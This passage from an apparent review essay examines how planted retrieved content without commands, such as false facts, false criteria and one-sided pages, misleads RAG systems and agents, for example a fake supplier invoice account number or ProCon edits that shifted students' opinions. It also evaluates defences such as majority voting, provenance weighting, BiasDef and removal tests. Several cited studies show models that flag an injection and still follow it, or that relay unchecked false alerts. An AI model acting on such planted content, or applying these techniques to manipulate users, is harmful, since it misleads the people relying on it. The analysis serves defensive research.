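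Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 at most. In every combination, the agents sometimes adopted the neighbouring answer. These effects are modest compared with those of outright falsehoods, but a fact-checker would find nothing false in the documents.

The planted facts had a stronger effect when they looked more like a finished answer, and when they came later in what the agent read. Neither change makes a fact more relevant to the question. Liu and colleagues similarly found that false criteria worked much better when they came with a ready-made conclusion. Models seem to rely more on text that already draws a conclusion, though neither study tested that explanation directly.

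Wording can mislead even when the facts stay the same. In one of Wu and Saxena's examples, the ordinary answer to a question about the HPV vaccine states that extensive trials support its safety. The manipulated answer calls the vaccine "generally considered safe" and then dwells on some experts' concerns about lasting fatigue. Some experts may well have raised such concerns, but the second answer would still give readers a poor idea of the overall evidence.

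Wu and Saxena doubt that framing could work as a separate attack. They argue that framing affects how a passage expresses its stance, and that changing the framing without changing the stance is unlikely to alter what users believe. They didn't test this claim, and it seems doubtful in cases like the vaccine answer, where both versions accept that the vaccine is safe and differ mainly in emphasis.

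### Effects on readers' opinions

Most of these studies measure only the model's answer. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) also tested the effect on people. Their attack targets a whole topic at once. They took documents arguing for one side of a public debate from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against controversial proposals, and edited them so that the system would retrieve them for many related questions.

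They first measured the effect on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and scored each answer 0 if it opposed the proposal, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was in favour. With the attack, the score changed by about 0.49 on average. But it changed by about 0.24 even without an attack, because the models don't give the same answer every time. The attack therefore accounts for roughly half of the change, or an eighth of the scale. The measure also counts changes in either direction, so some answers may have moved away from the position the attacker wanted.

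In their user study, Gong and colleagues divided 54 college students into two groups of 27. One group used a question-answering system with ordinary documents, and the other used the manipulated version. Neither group knew the purpose of the study. The students asked about each of two topics over three rounds, then rated their position on a seven-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour).

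| Question | Direction of the attack | Average with ordinary documents | Average with manipulated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people become vegetarian? | In favour | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Should humans colonise space? | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Both differences come to about one point on the original scale, which is a lot for three rounds of questions. The attack also seems to have worked against a view most of the students held, since those with the ordinary system clearly favoured colonising space.

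The groups were small, though, and the students rated their views only after using the system. If the second group already contained more vegetarians, that would have looked like an effect of the attack. Chance is a less likely explanation because the ratings on both topics differed in the intended direction, but the study covered only two topics. The ratings also don't show whether the difference lasted.

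## Why content without an order is harder to defend against

Most defences against injection look for an order, or for signs that a model is obeying one. An invoice with a false account number gives them nothing to find. That explains why current tools miss such content, but there is also an argument that better tools of the same kind would miss it too. It has five premises:

1. A defender can often recognise an order without knowing whether anything in the document is true.
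2. A false claim, a false criterion or a one-sided selection has no comparable mark.
3. Users want retrieved documents to change the answer, so a defence can't simply block their influence.
4. A defence must therefore separate proper from improper influence, which takes knowledge of what is true, what the document leaves out, or what its author intended.
5. That knowledge is often missing when the model reads the document.

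The argument is mostly sound. It is strongest for one-sided selections and for facts that nobody else has published, and weakest for false criteria.

### What existing defences assume

Breitinger and colleagues observe that current defences are designed to isolate or detect injected instructions. A known-answer test, for example, flags a document only if the document stops a separate model from repeating a random string. An invoice with a false account number doesn't do that, so it passes. The researchers point out that DataSentinel, which uses such a test, by design doesn't flag text that only makes a false claim. Further training wouldn't help, because the test measures whether a text takes control of a model, which a false claim doesn't do.

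OpenAI has compared filtering out disguised instructions to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Content without an order may be even harder to filter out, because a one-sided page, unlike a lie, may contain nothing false.

### Two identical pages

Suppose a town is about to vote on a new bypass. A resident who wants the road publishes a page listing six real benefits. A construction company that hopes to build the road publishes an identical page. Neither page mentions a published study that predicts flooding, which the resident has never heard of and the company decided to leave out. A voter asks an assistant whether the bypass is a good idea, and the assistant retrieves one of the two pages.

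Only the company's page is planted content, but, as with the identical product reviews earlier, a detector that sees only the text must give both the same score. The cost of this is easy to calculate. Suppose attackers copy a random honest page in a share *c* of cases and write something distinctive in the rest. If the detector flags a share *f* of honest pages, the share *r* of planted pages it catches can't exceed

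$$r\le c\,f+(1-c)$$

If 90% of planted pages are copies and the false-positive rate is 1%, even a detector that catches every distinctive page would catch at most 10.9% of the planted ones. If attackers only copy, the detection rate *r* equals the false-positive rate *f*, and the detector does no better than flagging pages at random. More training data can't change this, because the text of a copied page contains nothing that shows it was planted.

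An attacker who needs to give an order usually can't copy an honest page, since few honest pages contain the right order. Having to add something is what exposes the attacker. (A setup guide is an exception, because honest guides are full of commands.)

The thought experiment shows that text alone can't identify an attacker, but it is a much weaker argument that nobody can protect the answer. Both copies of the page omit the flood study, so the voter has little reason to care who wrote the page, and an assistant that found the study would give a better answer in either case. When true documents misled their search agents, Zhang and colleagues similarly blamed the way the agents used them, since the same evidence can mislead a careless agent or give a careful one a useful clue.

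### Recognising an order

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, compares two messages to an agent that is buying airline tickets. Both offer a ticket for £100. One tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, and the other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. Anyone can object to the first without knowing the seller. The second is a bargain if the promise is true and may be a fraud if it isn't, and no one can tell which from the wording.

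Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, found a similar contrast in an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They planted three false alerts, one per test case, in a compliance dashboard that the agent read. Two of the alerts contained an instruction to update a record. The agent checked one of these against four sources and left the record unchanged. It identified the other as a prompt injection, although its warning repeated the planted value. The third alert contained only a claim that two parts of a system didn't match. The agent accepted this claim without checking it and included it in an incident report addressed to a vice-president.

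The researchers conclude that statements get past all the agent's defences, but three cases on one model are far too few to support that. The alerts also differed, since two required the agent to change a record and the third only required it to repeat a claim. The same paper also reports evidence against the conclusion. When web dashboards displayed false data, the agents preferred the values in their own files, and the attack failed on every model.

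Orders can be hard to recognise too, as Biswas found with harmless-sounding orders inside documents. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, found that even strong detectors reject many harmless pages. Recall also fell by 14 to 16 percentage points when the models read pages in Markdown, a simple text format, although the whole injection was still there.

Even so, the benchmark gives some evidence that models can recognise injected orders. In 74% of the cases where one of the 15 models followed an injection, that model also flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%. Breitinger and colleagues saw something similar within a single run, when a small model considered that a planted note might be an attack and then followed its instruction to make a network request.

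These models could recognise the order but still followed it. A developer can partly fix this by checking each page for orders first and withholding any that fail, though this also withholds some harmless pages. The same check wouldn't help against a false account number, which contains no order to detect.

### Traces of a false claim

Style is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Schlichtkrull cites research in which even human experts did no better than chance at detecting deception, and notes that language models can imitate the style of truthful writing.

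But a claim with no obvious mark in its text can still leave traces in how the model processes it. Liu and colleagues measured how much attention a model gave to the developer's instruction when an email, comment or review contained a false rule. They used the score from Attention Tracker, which was built to detect orders. The score fell on all three tasks, though less than it did with planted orders, and the researchers could still separate the attacked texts from the clean ones.

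It is unclear how much this would help in practice. The planted rules came with a worked argument and added about 200 tokens, while the clean texts had nothing added, so a long honest passage might lower the score too. A more basic problem is that the score measures influence, and users often want a document to have a lot of it. A shift of attention away from the instruction is suspicious in a spam filter, which should judge an email by the developer's standard, but an assistant asked for ACME's income should pay close attention to the earnings report.

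Some documents also contradict themselves. Breitinger and colleagues describe a photograph whose recorded GPS position doesn't match the scene it shows. A human examiner might never open the location data, but a model that receives both could compare them. Schlichtkrull mentions fake marketplace listings meant to catch automated buyers, whose text warns human shoppers away. An agent could avoid the trap by reading the listing properly. More careful attackers won't leave such clues, and the bypass page contains none.

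### Documents that are supposed to change the answer

Schlichtkrull calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug". An assistant that no document could persuade would be safe from false claims but useless for research. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues similarly note that untrusted sources may contain information the task requires.

Thornton tested deleting every comment from code before a model reviewed it. This removes any false assurance that the code is safe, but the weaker models then found fewer flaws because they also lost helpful context.

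Teaching a model to be selective is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that mixes useful evidence with misleading statements and text that resembles instructions. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, fully succeeded on 22.5% of 325 examples. After training for this skill, it reached 25.5% or 26.5%, depending on how the researchers scored its answers during training. That is 10 to 13 more examples, which may well be chance. A larger model might do much better, but these results give little reason to expect that a small amount of extra training will solve the problem.

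A document's influence on how its facts are judged seems easier to rule out, because a user may need those facts without wanting its author to set the criteria. A defence could reject the false rule about links because only the developer may define spam, without checking whether anything in the email is true.

This works when someone has set the criteria in advance, but people often haven't. Someone who asks for a good laptop for video editing may not know which features matter, and would reasonably expect the assistant to get that from a buying guide. In the loan example, the assistant should take the income rule from the lender's handbook and never from the applicant's letter, even if the sentences are identical. The defence then has to establish where the rule came from and who had the authority to set it. That is easier than establishing whether an arbitrary claim is true, which is the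 main reason false criteria are less of a problem in principle than false facts. In practice, a model still has to identify that a sentence sets a criterion, which the models tested by Liu and colleagues often failed to do.

### What a defence has to know

The fourth premise groups truth, completeness and intent together, but different kinds of planted content require different knowledge:

| Planted content | What the defence has to know | Where it might find out |
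|---|---|---|
| A false account number on an invoice | Which account belongs to the supplier | The supplier's earlier invoices |
| A true page that lists only the benefits of a bypass | What the page leaves out | Other pages about the bypass |
| A false rule in an email about what counts as spam | Who may define spam | The developer's instruction |
| ACME's true income for the wrong year | Which year the user asked about | The user's question |

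The cases in the last two rows require no research, because the model already has the developer's instruction and the user's question. The premise is therefore too broad. Some improper influence results from careless reading, and better models may well make fewer such mistakes.

The table also leaves out the author's intent. Intent matters to someone who wants to block a website or hold its owner responsible, though Franklin and colleagues warn that it is hard to trace an agent's output back to the content that influenced it. But a supplier's clerk who mistypes an account number does the same damage as a fraudster, and the user needs the agent to catch both.

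Completeness may be the hardest of the three to establish. A false account number conflicts with the true one, so a defence that finds the true one can detect a problem. The bypass page is one-sided but doesn't conflict with anything, so an assistant has to search for information the page leaves out, and it can't be sure when it has searched enough.

### When the knowledge is missing

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented attacks, ten in each of six areas. Each model had to decide whether to include a retrieved document in a summary for its user. On average, the models included 89% of the documents. The rate was 71% for finance and 75% for healthcare, but 99.5% for charity appeals. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected every healthcare document but included every charity appeal.

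The models are from 2025 and there were only ten documents per area, but the pattern makes sense. A model learns a lot about medicine in training but can't have learned anything about a relief fund that someone set up yesterday. Schlichtkrull notes that donations tend to peak immediately after a disaster, when an agent may not be able to find reliable information about a new charity.

The same models did much better when Schlichtkrull supplied the missing knowledge. Given a sentence refuting the document and a critical note about its source, GPT-4.1 relayed 7% of attacks, down from 90%, and several other models relayed none. This suggests that the models had failed mainly because they lacked information.

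The result probably overstates their effectiveness, though. Every document in the test was an attack and every refutation was correct, so a model that rejected anything with a warning attached would have had a perfect score. Schlichtkrull also acknowledges that the best fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real-world claims.

Thornton's code reviewers benefited from outside knowledge too. They found 96.9% of the flaws when they also received the results of a conventional program that scans code for known problems. Thornton had used such programs to confirm every flaw in the test, so the results were bound to help. Even so, adding this independent source worked better than deleting the untrusted comments.

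Whether the knowledge is missing therefore depends on the reader's situation as well as the document. An agent that can't open a supplier's earlier invoices is much worse off than one that can, but its developer can give it access. The gap is harder to close for a new charity or an invented research finding, because the attacker may be the only source of information about it.

### What the attacker gives up

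An order can name the exact action an attacker wants, but a claim works only if the model believes it, considers it relevant and draws the intended conclusion. Thornton's false assurances failed, perhaps partly because the model also had the code, which contradicted them.

The same kind of text can be much more effective in another task. Thornton cites HACKODE, an attack in which planted comments led models to write insecure code 76% of the time. A model writing code has no finished code to check the comments against.

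Wei and colleagues found that an attacker could overcome an agent's preference for its own data by giving it a reason to doubt that data. False regulatory alerts worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the correct figures but came to treat them as a legal risk. Only severe alerts worked, however, and placing alerts on every dashboard at once made the agents suspicious. An attacker who can't test the victim's system would have to guess how many alerts would raise suspicion. This guesswork doesn't always hinder the attacker much, since a single planted document often misled the deep-research agents mentioned earlier.

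An attacker who leaves out the order also gives up some kinds of harm. A false claim about a bypass won't normally make an assistant send out its user's passwords, because the task doesn't call for that. In the forensic setting, Breitinger and colleagues note that if a model can't write files or use the network, an attacker can corrupt only its conclusions. They add that restricting permissions and network access will "protect the workstation, not the conclusion".

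This is less reassuring when the task itself involves a consequential action, such as paying an invoice. If the agent only writes a report, the harm depends on what a person does with it. The vice-president who received the false incident report might have delayed a software release for no reason. Franklin and colleagues warn that such effects may appear long after the agent read the planted text, when it may be hard to establish what caused them.

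## Checking sources, balance and influence to protect conclusions

An agent can catch a false account number on an invoice by comparing it with the contract and the record of the last payment, even if nothing in the invoice's wording looks suspicious. Comparing sources is one way to protect a conclusion without searching the text for instructions. A developer can also give more weight to sources that few people could have altered, filter a set of passages that leans to one side, or measure how much a single passage changed the answer.

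Without such checks, the risk grows with each altered passage. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on claims that it had to verify against retrieved evidence. Corrupted evidence fooled the system 35.7% of the time with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three, compared with 0.4% with none. (These figures replace earlier ones, in which a programming error had put a corrupted passage into the supposedly clean baseline.)

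### One answer per passage

An ordinary system gives the model all the retrieved passages at once, so a planted passage can affect how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, which runs the model on each passage separately, so that a planted passage controls only the answer generated from it, and then combines the answers.

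The researchers define the guarantee for one question at a time. Let *P* be the retrieved passages, *a* the correct answer, and 𝒜(*P*, *k*′) the collection of all the passage sets an attacker could create by planting up to *k*′ passages, with any content and in any position. If *r*′ is the system's answer to such a set and *M* scores its quality, the system is τ-robust when

$$M(r',a)\ge\tau\quad\text{for every }P'\in\mathcal{A}(P,k')$$

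For a question with one right answer, *M* is either 1 or 0, and τ = 1 means that no attacker who plants *k*′ passages can make the system answer wrongly, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated with adaptive attacks had no such guarantee.

When the possible answers form a fixed list, the system can take a majority vote. Let *n*₁ be the number of honest passages that support the most common answer, and *n*₂ the number that support the runner-up. The attacker can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up, so the outcome is certain if

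$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

### Five passages, with one planted and then three

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, and the system retrieves five documents that give the supplier's account number. One is a planted invoice. The others are the contract, an earlier invoice, the record of the last payment and the supplier's web page. The agent reads each document separately, and the four genuine ones give the same number. The margin among them is 4, which is more than the planted invoice's one vote, so the invoice can't change the result whatever it contains.

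The guarantee still holds under some honest error. If the web page gives an old number, the margin falls to 3 − 1 = 2, which is still enough. If the earlier invoice is also too faint to read, the margin falls to 2 − 1 = 1, and an attacker who happened to support the old number could force a tie.

Now suppose the attacker plants three documents: a false invoice, a letter about new bank details and a payment reminder. They push the earlier invoice and the web page out of the top five. The contract and the payment record still agree, but the false number wins by three votes to two.

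No vote of this kind can guarantee a right answer once half the passages are planted. In tests with ten passages, Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy, the share of questions with a guaranteed right answer, fell to zero when five were planted. They point out that even a person relying only on those passages couldn't answer accurately if the malicious ones outnumbered the useful ones.

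### Guarantees and costs

With one planted passage out of ten, RobustRAG could guarantee the right answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions about the news, depending on the model. For news questions that needed a short written answer, the share was 31–38%. These guarantees are pessimistic because they cover every conceivable attack. On the short-answer questions, one version of the system was guaranteed to get 38% right but got 72% right under the two kinds of attack the researchers ran.

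Written answers are harder to count than multiple-choice ones, since software has to recognise "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model answer from those keywords alone. A second version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so one planted passage can't shift any token's total by more than 1.

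Both versions lose information. When one model wrote short biographies without any attack, its average quality score fell from 78.4 out of 100 to 64.8 with keywords, and to 71.2 with the better of two settings for adding probabilities. The system also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. Reading passages separately makes it hard to answer questions that require combining them, such as how much ACME's income grew between two annual reports. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

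Long reports are also harder to protect because they contain many conclusions. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) notes that majority-vote guarantees apply where the system makes a single decision from the vote. A research agent would need to identify every claim in its report and find several sources for each.

### Later versions of the vote

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a search for the largest group of documents that don't contradict one another. The main model first answers from each document separately. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software then tries every combination of documents to find this group. The main model then receives the group's documents in full. In the example with one planted invoice, the group would be the other four documents.

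Because the model gets whole documents instead of keywords, it writes better long answers. On the biography task, Llama 3.2 3B scored 73 with no attack, compared with 56 for the keyword version of RobustRAG, and at least 71 with one document under attack. The main tests used planted instructions, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false facts, which are more relevant here.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for disagreement between passages in the internal state of a separate small model, the encoder. The encoder processes the question alone and then with each passage. The software records how each passage shifts the encoder's internal state, subtracts the average shift, and removes passages whose remaining shift points away from the majority's. With one planted passage out of ten, this cut the attack success rate from 24–65% to 3–11% across three small models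 and three sets of questions.

Quan and colleagues emphasise a case in which accuracy without an attack stayed at 82%. But with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy without an attack fell on all three sets of questions, from 78% to 71%, from 76% to 61% and from 86% to 72%. These are large losses in accuracy for a system that attackers rarely target.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare combinations of passages instead of single ones. The software forms every possible subset of a given size and finds a central one that lies close to more than half of the others. More than half of the subsets must be free of planted text. For *K* passages, ε of them planted, and subsets of size *n*, this means

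$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

Ten passages form 45 pairs. With two planted passages, 28 pairs are clean, but with three, only 21 are, less than half. The method therefore tolerates fewer planted passages than a simple vote. Its guarantee also limits only how much the combined passages' meaning can shift, and changing an account number could be a small enough shift to stay within that limit.

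The table compares how many planted passages out of ten each guarantee can allow.

| Method | Planted passages allowed | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 | All the honest passages give the same answer |
| Largest group without contradictions | 4 | The software detects every contradiction and raises no false alarms |
| The same, with some detection errors | 2 | Errors are rare, and the guarantee is only a high probability for large sets |
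| Outliers inside an encoder | 4 | Honest passages cluster tightly, well apart from planted ones |
| Pairs of passages | 2 | None, but the guarantee doesn't cover the answer itself |

The extra conditions matter in practice. When Quan and colleagues planted four passages out of ten, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one, even though most passages were still honest. A possible reason is that one of the proof's conditions limits how far apart the honest passages can be, and that limit shrinks in proportion to (*k* − 2*k*′)/*k*. This ratio is 0.8 with one planted passage and 0.2 with four, so with four the honest passages have to be four times as close together.

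*TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines checks when documents enter the collection, when the system retrieves them and when the model answers. It originally assumed that the later checks would work as long as planted passages were a minority, but measurements showed that this overstated the safe range by a factor of two. Agreement within its checking panel was also negatively correlated with correctness.

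### When the minority is right

Voting protects mainly against false facts that other sources contradict. It does little against a one-sided selection such as the bypass page, which doesn't contradict other sources. It is also no help to a mail filter, which checks a single email without other sources to compare it with.

The more serious problem is that the vote also rejects honest sources that disagree with the rest. If the supplier really has changed banks, the new invoice is correct, and the contract, the earlier invoice, the payment record and the web page are all out of date. The vote still rejects the new number by four to one, just as it rejected the fraud. It would also reject the first article to correct a widely repeated error.

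Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the encoder that an attacker can't easily erase. But their software measures distance from the majority, so it would probably flag a true claim that most sources contradict in much the same way. Their experiments compared planted falsehoods with ordinary retrieved passages and didn't test that case.

*GuardRAG* (2026) treats agreement in almost the opposite way. It removes duplicates, groups the remaining passages by meaning, and discards groups that look coordinated. This works against an attacker who plants many similar passages, but it is weak when the system retrieves only a few of them. According to the paper, honest passages that agree closely can also look coordinated, so the defence may discard good evidence. Four similar passages might come from four people who checked a fact or from one person who invented it, and a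 developer needs to know who wrote them to tell the difference.

A sensible compromise is to stop and ask when sources disagree. An agent that finds a new account number in one document and the old number in four shouldn't pay either account until someone has confirmed the change through a known phone number. For a question about facts, the system could give the majority answer and mention the dissenting source. Neither approach suppresses honest minority sources, though both give the user more to read.

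### Who could have written each source

In the example with three planted documents, anyone could have emailed the false invoice, the letter and the reminder, but only the company's own staff could have changed the contract file or the payment record. A developer can use this provenance to give each document a weight. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of document *i* and *a*ᵢ is the answer it supports, the total for an answer *a* is

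$$W(a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}w_i$$

Suppose each of the two internal documents has a weight of 1 and each outside email has a weight of 0.2. The genuine number then gets 2 and the false one 0.6, even though the planted documents outnumber the honest ones. The earlier guarantee still holds with weights in place of votes, provided the margin among the honest documents exceeds the total weight of the planted ones, as it does here (2 against 0.6).

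The weight given to a retrieved text should depend on everyone who could have changed it, which the web address doesn't always show. A shop may control most of its page but let any customer write a review, so the product description and the reviews need separate weights. For the most important facts, a developer might exclude outside sources altogether, for example by accepting account numbers only from the payment system.

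Provenance also helps with false criteria. The layered system of Ahmed and colleagues uses each text's source to decide how much authority the text has, so that a retrieved document can't override the operator's policy. They built it to stop planted instructions, but the same ranking could prevent an email from redefining spam. Authority doesn't determine credibility, since a supplier has no authority over the agent but is still the best source for its own bank details.

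On the open web, a system rarely has information about who could have edited a page, so Shen and colleagues use search rank as a substitute. They argue that a top position is hard to obtain because search engines have fought manipulation of their results for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues had rejected this kind of information as too easy to manipulate. Each side may be right about a different kind of system. A large search engine can consider a site's reputation, but a plain embedding search compares only meaning, so a high rank there shows that a passage is relevant but gives little information about who wrote it.

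For larger sets, Shen and colleagues retrieve 50 documents and repeatedly sample two at a time, giving each document 90% of the weight of the one ranked above it. With Mistral 7B, accuracy on news questions was 72% both with no attack and when the planted document came last. It fell to 68% when the planted document was in the middle and to 54% when it came first.

The researchers also report decent performance with up to 40% of the documents corrupted, but they corrupted the lowest-ranked documents first. With their standard weights, the lowest 20 of 50 documents together have less than 4% of the total weight. The result is useful because it shows that the system can ignore sources it already gives little weight, but it isn't evidence that the system could withstand planted text in 40% of its trusted sources, which would be close to the limit for any majority method.

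Weighting by source is the main way to protect an answer when most of the retrieved passages are planted. But if an attacker gets into a trusted source, weighting fails and does more harm than an equal vote would. It also depends on accurate source labels, which *TriShieldRAG* explicitly assumes. Weighting can also give too little influence to honest sources that aren't established. For example, a residents' group that publishes its own flood study may be right, but its new website would have little weight next to a construction company's established one.

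### Counting copies once

One person can write every text in a false majority, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments. If the system counted the three planted emails in the payment example as a single source, the genuine account number would win by two votes to one without any weights.

Deleting identical texts isn't enough. *TriShieldRAG* cites earlier results in which filtering out duplicates left an attack's success rate unchanged, presumably because the planted texts differed in wording. A better approach is to group documents by who controls them or where their information came from. This is easy for three emails from one sender but difficult for ten websites whose owners are unknown.

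The same rule has to apply to honest sources. If 40 newspapers print one news agency's report, they count as one source, so a single planted article could tie with all of them. Counting them once is still reasonable because they all depend on one reporter, and a mistake in the original would appear in every copy. The rule also helps minority views, because a popular claim no longer gains weight just by being repeated.

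### Measuring and restoring balance

A one-sided selection of passages needs a different check, because every passage may be true and come from a legitimate source. Wu and Saxena shifted models' answers in experiments by planting such passages, and they also built a defence called BiasDef. It uses their polarisation score, which is the projection of a passage's embedding vector onto the main axis of disagreement on a question.

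Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the vectors for three passages about carbon limits were (0.9, 0.4), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.4). The first number is the same in all three because the passages share a subject. Only the second number varies, so the scores are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.4. The method works without anyone labelling which passages are in favour.

BiasDef then uses the fact that an attacker wants passages that are both slanted and highly relevant. It takes a pool of candidates, 20 in the tests, and considers every possible relevance threshold *t*. At each one it compares the scores of the passages below the threshold with the scores of those above it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It chooses

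$$\hat t=\arg\max_t\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q_{<t}\,\middle\|\,q_{\ge t}\right)$$

where *q*₍<ₜ₎ and *q*₍≥ₜ₎ are the distributions of scores on the two sides. It discards everything above the threshold and returns the most relevant passages from the rest. If the eight most relevant passages all strongly favoured carbon limits and the other twelve were mixed, the threshold would fall between the two groups, and the model would receive five of the twelve.

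Even when there are no planted passages, the procedure chooses a threshold and discards the passages above it. This probably explains why the share of relevant honest passages it retrieved fell from 0.64 to 0.56 when there was no attack. The filter also added an average of 465 milliseconds per question, which is short compared with the time a model takes to write an answer.

BiasDef reduced bias in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6 compared with no defence, averaged over tests with one, five and ten planted passages.

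| Questions | Model | Reduction in bias |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, Wikipedia pages | GPT-4.1 | 8.6-fold |
| Open questions, Wikipedia pages | DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 6.3-fold |
| Open questions, Wikipedia pages | Llama 3 8B | 5.1-fold |
| HotpotQA (factual questions, partly rewritten as open ones) | Not stated with the result | 4.9-fold |
| Reddit discussions | Not stated with the result | 2.5-fold |

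These reductions are large, but they are averages. BiasDef removed every planted passage from the top five for more than 70% of the Wikipedia questions. With five or ten planted passages, about one in five retrieved passages was still planted on average. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of questions, for which about half of the retrieved passages were probably still planted, so users asking those questions would have had little protection.

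Other ways of diversifying the results reduced bias less than BiasDef. A method that avoids choosing similar passages left 4.3 times as much bias as BiasDef. Wu and Saxena also tested a defence by Wang and colleagues that adds random noise to the question's vector and merges the results of several searches. It left 6.0 times as much bias as BiasDef, only slightly less than the 6.3 times with no defence. Wang and colleagues combine this search with instructions that guide the model towards a fairer answer, but the comparison seems to have covered only the search.

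### What counts as balance

Wu and Saxena define bias as a shift away from what the system would have retrieved without the attack, so BiasDef isn't designed to produce equal numbers of passages on each side. This makes sense for a question such as whether the HPV vaccine is safe, where equal space for both sides would misrepresent the evidence. But if the honest documents already lean one way, like the start-up news that consisted mostly of successful funding rounds, BiasDef isn't designed to correct the imbalance.

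An honest passage can also have the features that BiasDef treats as suspicious. A campaign group's detailed page about a bypass may strongly support the project and be more relevant than anything else in the collection. The filter can't distinguish that page from a construction company's copy of it, and might discard both. A mildly worded minority view is less likely to be discarded, particularly if it ranks below the threshold. The defence therefore penalises strong and relevant opinions more than rare ones.

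Wu and Saxena prove that BiasDef makes no errors if every planted passage is more relevant than every honest one. Errors increase as the two groups overlap. They argue that weakening the slant makes planted passages harder to detect but also less effective, and that an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the honest passages to avoid this tradeoff. It is reasonable to assume that attackers lack this knowledge for a private collection, but less so for the open web, where anyone can read the competing pages. The reported experiments also don't include an attacker who adapts to the filter.

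The assumption about relevance also conflicts with the one behind ranking weights. Shen and colleagues trust the highest-ranked documents most, while BiasDef discards them. Shen and colleagues' method can work with a well-defended search engine and BiasDef with a plain embedding search, the settings they were designed for, but using either in the wrong setting could make the answers worse.

### Removing a passage

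The remaining checks measure influence directly. In a removal test, the system answers once with all the passages and then again with each one left out. If *A*(*P*) is the answer from the full set *P*, the test flags passage *pᵢ* when

$$A(P\setminus\{p_i\})\neq A(P)$$

Unlike a vote, this test lets the model read the passages together. It can reveal the effect of a false fact, a false rule or a slanted page, because it depends only on whether the answer changes. A mail filter could apply it within a single email by leaving out one paragraph at a time. If the filter labels the email as safe only when a paragraph about which emails count as spam is included, that paragraph is worth checking.

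A flag doesn't prove an attack, because users want honest documents to influence the answer too. An honest document that disagrees with all the others and changes the model's answer would also be flagged, so deleting every influential passage would remove much of the best evidence. It makes more sense to tell the user that the answer depends on a single page, and perhaps to search for a second source.

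Several planted passages can hide one another's influence. If three of them support the same false account number, removing one leaves two, and the answer may well stay the same. In Fasolino's tests, two corrupted passages were enough to fool the system 54% of the time. The software could remove passages in groups, but the number of model runs rises quickly. For ten passages, removing each passage, pair and group of three in turn takes 175 extra runs, compared with ten for single passages alone. Grouping documents by source first would help, since one test could then leave out everything from the same sender.

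Removing a false passage also doesn't produce a right answer if the system can't retrieve any correct evidence. *RAGuard* (2026), which filters out suspected passages after retrieval, assumes that the collection contains the correct document. For a new charity whose only web page is a fraud, the best response would be "I don't know."

### Watching the model's attention

Measuring influence through attention takes less compute because it needs no repeated runs. Liu and colleagues found that Attention Tracker's score still separated clean inputs from those with planted criteria. They suggest using it to notice when a model stops basing its judgement mainly on the trusted instruction.

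This would suit a mail filter, and it doesn't depend on an honest majority. But Liu and colleagues show the separation only as a comparison of distributions, without a threshold, a false-positive rate or the share of attacks it would catch. They also describe the result only for their full attack, which includes a worked argument. The rules alone were about a quarter as long as the full attack, and a shorter text might draw less attention away from the instruction.

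The method is less promising for false facts. A changed account number on an invoice has the same length and position as the genuine one, and the agent has to read it to do its job, so attention would probably look normal. For minority views, the score doesn't depend on which side a text supports, but a long, unusual argument might lower it more than a short, conventional one. Before using the score, a developer would have to measure it on honest documents of that kind.

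## Limiting what a misled model can do

No check on sources or influence catches all planted content, so developers also limit what a misled agent can do. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so it uses ordinary software to cap the refunds. If the cap is $50 per refund and ten refunds a day, nobody can get more than $500 a day from one worker. The limit holds whether the customer gives an order or tells a convincing false story, and whether the worker is a person or a language model.

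### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis to decide where such limits belong. A source is anything an attacker can use to influence the system, such as a web page it reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, but an assistant that can't read outside text isn't much use, so most of these defences control the sink or what can pass from source to sink.

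Links are a sink because an address can carry data. If planted text persuades an assistant to open an address that contains the user's private details, the website's owner can read those details in the server's logs. The user may notice nothing, since an assistant can request an address in the background to load an image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the company's check, called Safe Url:

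1. A crawler records addresses that are public on the web. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the record.
3. If the address is there, it is unlikely to contain this user's private data, and ChatGPT loads it.
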